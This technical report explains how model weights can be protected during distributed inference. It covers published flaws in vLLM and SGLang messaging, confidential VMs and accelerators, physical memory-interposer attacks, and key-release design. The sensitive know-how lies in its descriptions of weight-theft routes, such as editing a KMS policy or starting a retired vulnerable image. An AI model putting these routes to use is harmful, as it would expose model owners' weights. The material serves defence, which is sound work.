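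A KV-cache transfer carries enough information about the prompt to replace it. In the sample program from vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, the decode host doesn't use the text of the prompt because the KV cache from the prefill host contains everything it needs. The operator should therefore protect these transfers as carefully as the prompts.

The transfers need a fast network. For production, Nvidia's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* calls for remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The first token took about 98 seconds over an ordinary connection, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds over RDMA.

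With Nvidia's GPUDirect, the adapter can directly access accelerator memory, which contains the weights as well as the KV cache. The parts it can reach depend on what the software registers for transfer. Jain and colleagues list poorly separated RDMA regions as one way another customer in the same data centre might reach a model.

Fast networking can weaken the isolation around the worker too. vLLM's troubleshooting advice for Kubernetes, a widely used orchestration system, is to run every container in privileged mode and on the host's network when using InfiniBand. A privileged container has nearly the rights of the host's administrator, so an attacker who took over one worker could read the other workers' memory and any checkpoint on the disk.

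vLLM neither encrypts nor authenticates traffic between hosts by default, and its security guide tells operators to put the hosts on an isolated network. The same applies to PyTorch Distributed, the library that vLLM uses for much of this traffic, which accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Operators who need encryption have to add it outside vLLM, for example with IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the network level. (Some accelerators can encrypt the direct links between them in confidential mode.)

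### When a text channel gives access to the weights

Whether the KV-cache channel works as a boundary that only text crosses depends on what the receiving program does with a message, as flaws disclosed since 2024 show. Many of these flaws involve pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Pickled data can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so a program that loads pickled messages from the network lets the sender run code on the receiving machine.

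vLLM had this problem in its integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between hosts. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the first case, from March 2025. An attacker could run code on the hosts at a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and the rating assumes access to a neighbouring network.

A second flaw followed in April. The vulnerable sockets accepted connections on all of a host's network interfaces, according to *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected only installations that used Mooncake, and the developers fixed it in version 0.8.5.

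OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a flaw in another vLLM channel for KV caches. A setting was meant to restrict the channel to a private network address, but PyTorch listened on every interface, as it does by default. An operator who followed the instructions would have relied on a boundary that did not exist, and could hardly have noticed the problem. The flaw affected only an older version of vLLM's engine with one particular type of transfer.

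Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* documents the combination of pickle and unauthenticated sockets in software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. The sockets used ZeroMQ, a common messaging library. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets exposed to the public internet, some clearly on production inference servers.

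New cases were still appearing in 2026. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described two in SGLang, one of them in a module for running parts of a model on separate machines. *CVE-2026-26220*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the node that coordinates the prefill and decode pools in LightLLM, another model server.

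These flaws change the count for the example. By the original count, an attacker on one decode host has 15% of the weights and needs seven more hosts to get the rest. But if the attacker can run code on every host that accepts messages from the compromised one, they can reach the other seven, and perhaps a prefill host with the full model. The count of eight holds only if each host treats messages from its own group as untrusted. vLLM on Ray does not do this, so its operators should treat the whole group as a single weight holder.

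The developers' fixes differ in how much they help against a compromised worker. Meta switched to JSON, a format that holds only data, and Modular made a similar change. A data-only format removes this route for both outsiders and an attacker who has taken over a worker. Nvidia added to each message a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. This keeps outsiders away, as an isolated network does, but a compromised worker has the key and is already on the network.

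## Deciding whether the host and its operator can read the weights

On each host in the example deployment, the administrator can read the weights on the local disk and in ordinary memory. If the model server runs in a virtual machine (VM), the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones, can read that VM's memory. A technician with the right equipment could record the data passing between the processor and the accelerators. Confidential computing can keep the weights from the administrator and the hypervisor, and to some extent from the technician.

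### What a confidential virtual machine changes

A confidential VM is a TEE that contains a whole operating system and the programs running on it. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of Nvidia's H100, reports that the encryption engine sits in the processor's memory controller, so the memory modules hold only ciphertext.

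The accelerator is a separate device with its own memory, so it needs a confidential mode of its own. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200:

1. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the accelerator, which then runs only firmware signed by Nvidia.
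2. The driver inside the confidential VM and the accelerator's firmware set up shared encryption keys.
3. The VM checks the accelerator's attestation before running any program on it.
4. To load weights, the driver encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The accelerator copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory.
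5. Before the VM shuts down, the accelerator clears its state and destroys the keys.

Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to data about the accelerator's health. A developer mode leaves the counters on while still encrypting all traffic. An owner who checked only for encryption would miss the difference, but an accelerator in developer mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025).

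To use this in the example deployment, the operator would run each model server in a confidential VM with the host's eight accelerators attached. The operator would also have to change how the weights are stored after decryption, because a confidential VM encrypts memory but not disks. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX users must encrypt the file system themselves. If the hosts kept writing decrypted weights to an unencrypted local disk, the administrator could copy the whole model from it.

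The table shows the new classification, assuming the disk is encrypted and the KMS releases the key only to a confidential VM running approved code.

| Component | Ordinary serving | Confidential VM and accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Weight holder | Ciphertext carrier |
| Local disk | Weight holder | Ciphertext carrier |
| Model server and the operating system inside the VM | Weight holder | Weight holder |
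| Accelerators | Weight holder | Weight holder |
| KMS | Indirect holder | Indirect holder |
| Build system | Indirect holder | Indirect holder |

### What the model owner still has to trust

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what a confidential VM does not protect against: a malicious VM image, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs what it processes, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels (indirect signals such as timing) and physical attacks.

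Vulnerable inference code is probably the most common of these problems. The pickle flaws in vLLM and SGLang would work just as well in a confidential VM, because an attacker who exploits one runs code inside the VM, where the weights are. A confidential VM also contains an entire operating system, whose flaws can expose the weights too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the program needs.

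They also recommend letting every party audit the source code and using a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. The parties can then check that the program in the TEE matches the code they audited. Without this check, whoever builds the program could add a function that leaks the weights, and attestation would confirm that the altered program was running as intended.

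The owner also has to trust the chip makers. Each Nvidia accelerator's attestation reports rely on a unique key burned into the chip during manufacture. Most of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what its parts do from intercepted messages and Nvidia's patents. Under the rule for indirect holders, Nvidia and the maker of the processor both belong on the list, because someone who controlled their signing keys could approve altered firmware or forge attestations, and so could obtain the weights.

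Attestation also has to reject old firmware, because a verifier that accepts any genuine chip, whatever its firmware version, would release the key to a machine with a known flaw. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. A compromised confidential VM also undermines the accelerator's protection.

### Three ways to extend the boundary to the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three designs, which differ in where the weights are decrypted and in what crosses the link to the accelerator.

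| Design | Where plaintext weights exist | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|
| One TEE, on the accelerator | Accelerator | Ciphertext |
| Two linked TEEs | Processor's TEE and accelerator | Ciphertext |
| Processor's TEE bridged to an ordinary accelerator | Processor's TEE and accelerator | Plaintext |

With a single TEE on the accelerator, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. Programs on the host pass along data they can't read and don't need a TEE of their own. This comes closest to the draft SL5 standard, under which only the chip may decrypt the data it receives. It would also prevent the operating system and most of the model server's code from reading the weights. Current model servers don't work this way, because they read and slice the weights on the CPU before sending them to the accelerators.

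Nvidia's products use two linked trusted execution environments. The model server decrypts the weights inside the confidential VM, and the driver encrypts them again for the accelerator. Existing software runs with few changes, but all of it is inside the trust boundary.

The bridged design is for accelerators without a confidential mode. Either the hardware lets only the processor's TEE use the accelerator, or the whole VM, including its accelerator, counts as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data on the link between the processor and the accelerator is unencrypted. The design can stop an administrator with only software access from reading the weights, but not a technician who records the traffic on the link.

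Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out the connections between accelerators, which matter for any model that needs more than one accelerator. On Hopper, eight accelerators can share a confidential VM, but traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, stays in plaintext. Blackwell encrypts it. Most of this traffic is intermediate results, so Hopper mainly exposes users' text. But if a load balancer moves experts between accelerators, their weights also cross Hopper's NVLink in plaintext.

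The protection also makes it harder to spread a model over several hosts. GPUDirect RDMA, the fast path between a network adapter and accelerator memory, does not work in confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues give a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. The version of the example with separate prefill and decode pools would lose the fast transfers it depends on. A larger protected domain would help with the decode groups. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack puts 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one domain, enough for a group of 64.

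### Plaintext or ciphertext in accelerator memory

Once the weights are in the accelerator's HBM, the host can't read them through any normal route. Sources disagree about whether the memory holds ciphertext. Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode controls access to HBM but leaves the contents in plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. The difference matters if an attacker can bypass the access controls, for example by probing the memory directly.

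The H100 holds the weights in plaintext in its memory while it runs a model. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory at runtime, and Chrapek and colleagues also describe the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as unencrypted.

The evidence on the B200 is weaker. Chrapek and colleagues write that its close relative, the B100, encrypts HBM, but they could not get one to test. Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not audit security. Nertney and Mandakolathur cover both generations and describe data as encrypted on every path into and out of the accelerator and decrypted inside it. They refer once to keys for "GPU memories" without explaining what those keys encrypt.

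Nvidia's release notes from the same month, August 2025, state that the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell product, encrypts its traffic with its external memory. They don't say this about the B200 or the Hopper accelerators. A plausible reason is that the RTX card's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, where a probe can reach them, while the others use HBM, which is in the same package as the processor.

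Nvidia's documentation therefore gives an owner no reason to assume that a B200 encrypts its HBM. The owner should classify both accelerators as holding plaintext weights, protected by access controls and by the difficulty of opening the package. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package to probe the memory technically hard and likely to destroy the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack.

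### Attacks with physical access

The processor's memory sits in removable modules, which makes it easier to reach than HBM. An attacker can put an interposer, a small circuit board that records or alters signals, between a module and its socket. Nertney and Mandakolathur's goals include protection against interposers on memory and on the accelerator link, and they exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks".

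In autumn 2025, three research teams showed that memory interposers could defeat the processors' TEEs at little cost:

| Attack | What it required | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access, a $50 interposer, DDR4 memory | Memory protection in Intel's SGX, an older TEE for single programs, and attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Physical access, equipment costing under $1,000, DDR4 memory | The attestation key of an SGX machine |
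| TEE.fail | Physical access, administrator rights, equipment costing under $1,000, DDR5 memory | Attestation for SGX and TDX, and the secrecy of keys inside an SEV-SNP machine |

TEE.fail matters most for model serving because it works on the current memory standard and affects the confidential VMs that Nvidia's accelerators depend on. The researchers could also forge the processor's attestation to make a workload appear to have Nvidia's GPU protection when it had none. Intel and AMD replied that their products' threat models exclude such physical attacks.

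The attacks do more than expose one machine's memory. Someone who extracts an attestation key from a server they own can use it to attest falsely that a TEE is running. If the KMS accepts any genuine processor, it could release the key to the weights to that person without them entering the operator's data centre. Guards and cameras around the 50 hosts would not help unless the KMS also checked which individual machine was requesting the key.

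If the owner treats the operator as an adversary, confidential VMs therefore protect well against remote administrators but much less well against staff who can open the servers. This weakness is a problem for SL4, which calls for TEEs that resist physical attack.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, by Jain and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to trust. It trusts the host, its operating system and its hypervisor, and tries to make the weights useless to attackers who read raw memory or traffic from outside. Jain and colleagues consider three positions for such an attacker:

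- another customer's VM, or a host that takes no part in serving the model but can reach the accelerator's memory
- another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed fabric
- a person with physical access who records the traffic on the link between processor and accelerator.

Each of these attackers gets raw bytes, whose predictable order normally lets the attacker rebuild the model. CloakLM removes that order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence, scattering their two-megabyte pages across the accelerator's physical memory, and filling spare capacity on the link with meaningless traffic. The model server keeps a map of the pages and runs as before.

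Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by copying an accelerator's memory and trying different arrangements of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. Because of CloakLM's extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. CloakLM took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator to rearrange the pages, which did not measurably slow inference when done once every 1,500 steps. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to startup for a model with eight billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion.

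The evidence for the other two positions is weaker. Jain and colleagues lacked the hardware to record traffic on the link, so they simulated the traffic from software traces. They attacked a small image classifier, not a language model. Scattering its layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. They did not test a hostile accelerator on the same fabric. All the tests used Nvidia L40S cards, which have no confidential mode and use GDDR6 memory, although the paper calls it HBM.

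The memory experiment also used a fairly simple attacker. Every scattered page still contains up to a million intact weights, and weights from the same matrix tend to have similar statistics. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses those similarities to sort the pages, or one who compares the pages with a public model that the owner's model was fine-tuned from.

CloakLM's threat model excludes anyone who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or who can read the map of pages. CloakLM therefore does not protect the weights from the operator's administrator, and it would not change any class in the table above. The paper describes its goal as making attacks harder, and on accelerators without a confidential mode, the added difficulty might justify a slower startup.

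### What confidential mode costs

Three benchmarks, including *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), give very different figures for the throughput lost in confidential mode.

| | Chrapek and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | One H100, rented from Azure | One H100, rented from Google Cloud | One to eight B200s on one host |
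| Models | Llama2 7B | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Seven, with up to 397 billion parameters |
| Throughput lost | 4–8% | 15.0% and 17.5% | 1–3% when tuned, 34–39% on unmodified SGLang |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by the confidential figure to get gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, while the table divides by the ordinary figure, as Asad and Grunseid do.

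Most of the rest probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations ran at nearly full speed, but each command from the processor to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with vLLM, the processor sent about 185 commands per decode step. That added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, so throughput fell by a third. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when each step does more work. Chrapek and colleagues likewise found that the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew.

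Unmodified SGLang had a different problem. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the accelerator starts the next step, but in confidential mode the accelerator had to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate thread and recording many commands as one reduced the performance loss on a single accelerator to under 1%. Nvidia also reports minimal overhead for Qwen 3.5 on SGLang.

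With several accelerators, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that software can't remove. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s and 1.5% on four, and the four delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight. The loss reached 14% when answers were 256 tokens long, because prefill sends a lot of data between accelerators at once and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

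Wang and colleagues did not measure where their loss came from, so they can't confirm this explanation. Their larger model uses only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its steps may therefore be short compared with the fixed delays, which would fit its larger loss. It also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, instead of about 40.

In the example deployment, the choice of software affects security as well as cost, because every host added to replace lost capacity would also hold plaintext weights. The operator would need 52 hosts instead of 50 to make up for a 3% loss, 61 for a 17.5% loss, and 77 for a 35% loss.

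### Talaria: keeping the weights outside the TEE

When the model owner also operates the machines, it may not need to hide the weights from the host, but its customers may still want to hide their text. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this case, Talaria. Most of the weights stay on the provider's ordinary accelerators. The customer controls a confidential VM that holds the text and the KV cache and performs the steps that need no large weight matrices, such as comparing tokens and choosing the next one.

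Whenever a step needs the weights, the VM hides its data by adding random numbers. If E is the data, W the weights and M the random mask, the provider receives E + M and returns

(E + M)W = EW + MW

The VM then subtracts MW to get EW. To find MW without knowing W, it sends the provider a fixed matrix P during setup and stores the product PW, which the provider returns. For each token, it picks a new secret matrix S and uses the mask M = SP, so it can compute MW as S(PW).

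Suppose W has two weights, 2 and 5, and P is (1, 3). The stored answer is 1 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. To process the data (4, 1) with S = 10, the VM adds (10, 30) and sends (14, 31). The provider returns 14 × 2 + 31 × 5 = 183. The VM subtracts 10 × 17 and gets 13, which equals 4 × 2 + 1 × 5.

In tests on four datasets, an existing attack recovered about 97.5% of prompt tokens from unprotected data and 1.34% with Talaria. Talaria did not change the model's answers. It had lower latency than two other designs based on confidential VMs, although none of the three could batch different customers' prompts during prefill.

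The mask is weaker than these results suggest, because the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested were not designed to use the provider's knowledge of P. In the example, knowing P tells the provider that the mask is always a multiple of (1, 3). Three times the first number minus the second is therefore the same before and after masking (3 × 4 − 1 and 3 × 14 − 31 both equal 11), so the provider learns this value without knowing S. Giving P more rows would hide more of the data, but PW would then reveal more about the weights. If P had enough rows to hide all the data, the VM could calculate W exactly.

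The secrecy of the weights also depends on the TEE more than the split implies. The VM holds the table that turns tokens into numbers, which is part of the weights. It also sees both E and EW for every token, and after several thousand tokens it would have enough equations to solve for W. Huang and colleagues rely on attestation, and allow only approved software to run, to stop the customer from solving for W. They assume both sides follow the protocol, and they exclude physical attacks. Under the classification used for the example, the provider's host is still a weight holder, and the customer's confidential VM is an indirect holder, even though it was designed to handle only text.

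## Storing weights encrypted and releasing the key

A confidential VM protects the weights only if the KMS gives their key to that VM and nothing else. In the example deployment, each of the 50 hosts now runs its model server in a confidential VM. The weights reach the VM encrypted, and the KMS sends the key separately, after the VM has proved what software it is running.

### The procedure, step by step

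The table follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, from a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the first of the 50 hosts. The design uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the checkpoint and the KMS's own key wraps (encrypts) the data key.

| Step | Who has plaintext weights | Who can use the data key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner generates a data key and encrypts the checkpoint | Owner's machine | Owner's machine |
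| 2. The KMS wraps the data key | Owner's machine | Owner's machine, KMS |
| 3. The owner uploads the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped key, then deletes its plaintext copies of both | No one, if the deletion is complete | KMS |
| 4. The operator starts the approved image in a confidential VM | No one | KMS |
| 5. The VM creates a key pair and sends the KMS the wrapped data key and an attestation containing the public key | No one | KMS |
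| 6. The KMS checks the attestation against its policy | No one | KMS |
| 7. The KMS unwraps the data key and returns it, encrypted to the VM's public key | No one | KMS, VM |
| 8. The VM decrypts the checkpoint and loads the accelerators | VM, accelerators | KMS, VM |

Wherever the table lists the KMS, it also means anyone who can change the KMS's policy.

The VM's public key has to be inside the attestation because the host carries every message between the VM and the KMS. If the VM sent the key separately, the host's administrator could substitute their own public key and receive a data key they could decrypt. The hardware signs the attestation, including the public key, so replacing the key would invalidate the signature. The attestation must also repeat a nonce, a random number the verifier has just issued. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* explains that this prevents anyone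 from replaying a previously captured response.

Several services may share the KMS's work. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a prototype on an Intel TDX virtual machine (VM) in Microsoft's cloud. An Intel service checks the VM's attestation and issues a signed token. A key broker checks the token against its own policy and asks the KMS for the key. The KMS applies a separate policy and returns the key to the broker, which encrypts it with the VM's public key.

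The broker therefore briefly has the key in usable form, which makes it an indirect holder. Intel's service is also an indirect holder, because it could issue a token for an attacker's public key. The KMS's separate policy helps only if it can detect a bad request from a broker the KMS normally trusts.

The prototype also takes shortcuts that an engineer should not copy. The model VM's configuration file contains the broker's administrator password, and the VM does not check the broker's TLS certificate, so someone who intercepted the connection might be able to collect the password. Bartock and colleagues explain that they stored secrets in a plain file only to make the demonstration easy to set up.

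The data key is only 32 bytes long, so the KMS never has to process the terabyte of weights. But AES-GCM, a common cipher, can encrypt at most 69 gigabytes as one message, so the software has to split the checkpoint into at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs a number that never repeats under the same key. If the software picks these numbers at random, the usual limit is about 4.3 billion pieces per key. At four kilobytes per piece, a one-terabyte checkpoint takes 244 million pieces, and the owner would pass the limit on the 18th encryption with the same key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely to reach such limits than most data. Generating a new data key for every encryption avoids the problem.

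### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestations. The owner can also run a KMS on its own machine, outside the cloud that serves the model. The third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, alongside the model server.

Suppose the developer in the example rents its hosts from a cloud provider and uses that provider's KMS. The policy lets only a confidential VM running the approved image unwrap the data key. An attacker then takes over the developer's cloud administrator account and does the following:

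1. The attacker finds the encrypted checkpoint in storage and copies it.
2. They look up which KMS key wrapped the data key.
3. They add a rule to that key's policy that allows the administrator account to decrypt.
4. They ask the KMS to unwrap the data key, and decrypt the checkpoint on a machine of their own.

The rule about confidential VMs is still in the policy, and no TEE has failed. The attack is quick because a single call to the KMS returns the 32-byte key that decrypts the whole terabyte of weights. The attacker can then restore the original policy. With an alert, the developer would learn of the edit, but only after the attacker had the key.

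The table shows what different attackers could obtain under each placement, leaving aside attacks on the TEE's hardware.

| Who is compromised | Cloud's KMS | Owner's machine | Inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's cloud administrator | Weights | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext only, if the policy is part of the attested code |
| Cloud provider | Weights | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext only, on the same condition |
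| Administrator of the owner's KMS machine | Does not apply | Data key | Does not apply |
| Anyone who can approve a new image and start it | Weights | Weights | Weights |

The main benefit of running the KMS on the owner's machine is that an attacker needs two accounts, one for the ciphertext and one for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it also eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy. This is true of an attacker in the cloud account, but an administrator of the owner's machine can still edit the policy there.

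This requires more engineering from the owner. Requests for the key may have to cross the internet, and the owner's staff have to protect the keys and write or maintain the code that validates attestations. If that code checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can start a malicious image and still receive the key.

Running the KMS inside the TEE prevents the edit only if the policy is part of the code that the hardware attests. If the KMS reads its policy from a file that the cloud administrator can replace, the original attack works again. RAND's conditions for SL4 effectively require running the KMS inside the TEE, because the key must originate there and never leave.

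It is also the hardest to operate, because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS may have to keep its key in encrypted memory and never shut down. If it shut down, the key would be lost, and the owner would need another copy of the weights to encrypt again. An operator could run several instances that pass the key to one another, but the rule for which programs may join would need as much protection as the policy itself.

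For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. The example's hosts need the key only at startup, so the KMS could be offline most of the time. A host that restarted at night would stay down until a person or an automatic process connected the KMS.

### Building and approving the image

The KMS identifies an image by its measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software the VM started with. Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes what a model provider should put in the image: the inference server, the attestation client and the few programs needed to start and monitor them. The image should have no SSH or other interactive login. A new driver or an edited configuration file changes the measurements, and the KMS withholds the key until someone approves the new values.

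A policy can list exact measurements or accept any image with a valid signature from the owner. With signatures, the owner doesn't have to edit the policy at every update, but anyone who can use the signing key can obtain the weights.

Sources differ on whether the image should be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume everyone can read it, so it must not contain the owner's secrets. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes an encrypted image. Encryption protects the provider's software, but a customer who can't inspect the image has to trust the provider not to log prompts. Nvidia suggests that the parties agree on signed files and measurements without full access to each other's code, and reserves source review or reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance.

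A build is reproducible only if every stage gives identical results each time it runs. There are usually three stages: compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the image for the TEE. A developer who can't make a build reproducible can use a tool such as BinDiff to compare the finished program with its source code.

The build tools also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino, who found that the setup for an Intel SGX build downloaded tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced those tools with versions that inserted malicious code.

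### Mistakes that leave the service working

The operator will notice within minutes if the key-release policy is too strict, because hosts won't start, but a policy that is too loose causes no errors, so the operator has to test for it with requests that should fail. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists such requests, including launches with an unapproved image, altered startup settings or an accelerator that isn't in confidential mode. The operator can run these tests with a harmless test key and keep the refusals as evidence.

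| Mistake | What an attacker can do | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The policy accepts debug mode | Read the key and weights from the VM's memory | A test VM in debug mode receives the test key |
| A retired, vulnerable image is still authorised | Start it and exploit the known flaw | The retired image receives the test key, or its measurements appear in recent KMS logs |
| Too many people can edit the policy | Take over any of their accounts | The list of accounts with edit rights is long, or the log contains edits that nobody approved |
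| The build system can alter the approved image | Add code that copies the weights | An independent build gives different measurements |
| A plaintext checkpoint is left over | Copy it without any key | A search of storage, backups and training machines finds it |
| Someone steals the ciphertext | Wait for a way to decrypt it | Storage logs show a large download with no matching key request |

Retired images are easy to overlook because the operator has already fixed the problem on its own machines. The most severe Mooncake flaw affected vLLM until version 0.8.5. An owner could build and approve an image with the new version, then update all 50 hosts. But if the KMS still accepted the old measurements, an attacker who controlled one host could start the old image there. That image would pass attestation and receive the key, and the attacker could then use the flaw to run code next to the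 plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve "rollback values" when they approve a new image. This makes sense when an update might fail. After a security fix, however, operators should keep the old values in their records but remove them from the active policy.

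Removing an image from the policy only stops future key releases. A VM that already has the weights can keep serving the model, and anyone who has copied the data key can always decrypt the ciphertext that was encrypted with it. Re-encrypting the same weights under a new key helps only if the attacker does not yet have the old ciphertext.

Every account that can edit the policy is an indirect holder, and so is every account that can add people to the group of editors. An audit that lists only the accounts with decryption rights would miss both kinds.

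Plaintext checkpoints are a particular problem when the owner trains the model outside a TEE, because the weights then exist unencrypted before the procedure begins. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The owner can secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the plaintext as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or it can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE. The second also protects the weights from the owner's staff, but it involves running all of the training under confidential computing.

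A thief might later be able to read stolen ciphertext by compromising the KMS or breaking the encryption. The key exchange is probably easier to break than the cipher on the checkpoint. A large quantum computer would break RSA, which Bartock and colleagues use to protect the data key on its way to the VM, but it would weaken AES much less, and 256-bit keys should leave enough margin. An attacker who had recorded the key exchange as well as the ciphertext might therefore recover the data key one day. If a checkpoint will still be sensitive in twenty years, the owner should use quantum-resistant encryption for the key exchange too.

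### The Weight Custody Manifest

These mistakes are harder to correct when the model runs on a customer's own machines. The customer controls the hosts and has the ciphertext, so the owner can rely only on the release policy. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open format for such policies, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and 91 tests.

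A manifest identifies one set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that a server must provide. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. Like the one in the procedure above, the key exchange uses a single-use challenge and a public key inside the attestation.

The broker must also know in advance which manifest to apply. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that valid signatures alone do not give a manifest authority. Otherwise, an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request.

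WCM also addresses the case where a VM keeps serving after the owner has withdrawn approval. The server must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. This depends on a clock that the customer can't slow down. Wiping the key would leave the decrypted weights in the accelerator's memory unless the server cleared them too. Siddique acknowledges that the server needs a suitable time source, and that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the program has erased anything from memory.

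The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique first submitted an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. He then submitted a different one, which the broker refused because it was not on the list. The demonstration used no real chip and loaded no weights.

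The 91 tests have the same limitation. They use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator's evidence, so passing them shows only that the policy logic works as written. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds. A builder using WCM would still have to test it on the hardware where the model will run. Even a correct check can't distinguish a signature made by the chip from one made by an attacker using a key extracted from the chip, as in the physical attacks described earlier.

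### Nvidia's design for customers' machines

Nvidia has published a more complete design for the same situation and last updated it in June 2026. Nvidia says it aims to let developers of frontier and proprietary models deploy them in environments that their customers control. The customer can then protect its data and depend less on an API that charges by use.

The model provider builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The customer's platform team, or a contractor, prepares the machines and starts the image. A verifier checks the evidence from the processor, the accelerators and the VM, and the key broker then sends the key to the VM. The server accepts requests only after it has decrypted the model.

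Nvidia also specifies what each party controls and what it must not see. The table adds the class each would have under the rule used for the example deployment.

| Party | What it controls | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, image, release policy | Weight holder |
| Platform operator | Hosts, firmware, storage, network | Ciphertext carrier |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, verifier, KMS | Indirect holder |
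| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools | Indirect holder |
| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts | Token-only component |

The software supplier must be trusted more than Nvidia implies. According to Nvidia's table, the supplier should not have production keys unless it also runs the key-release service. But the supplier's attestation client runs inside the VM and requests the key, so a malicious update could send the key elsewhere. The model provider would have to review each update before approving its new measurements.

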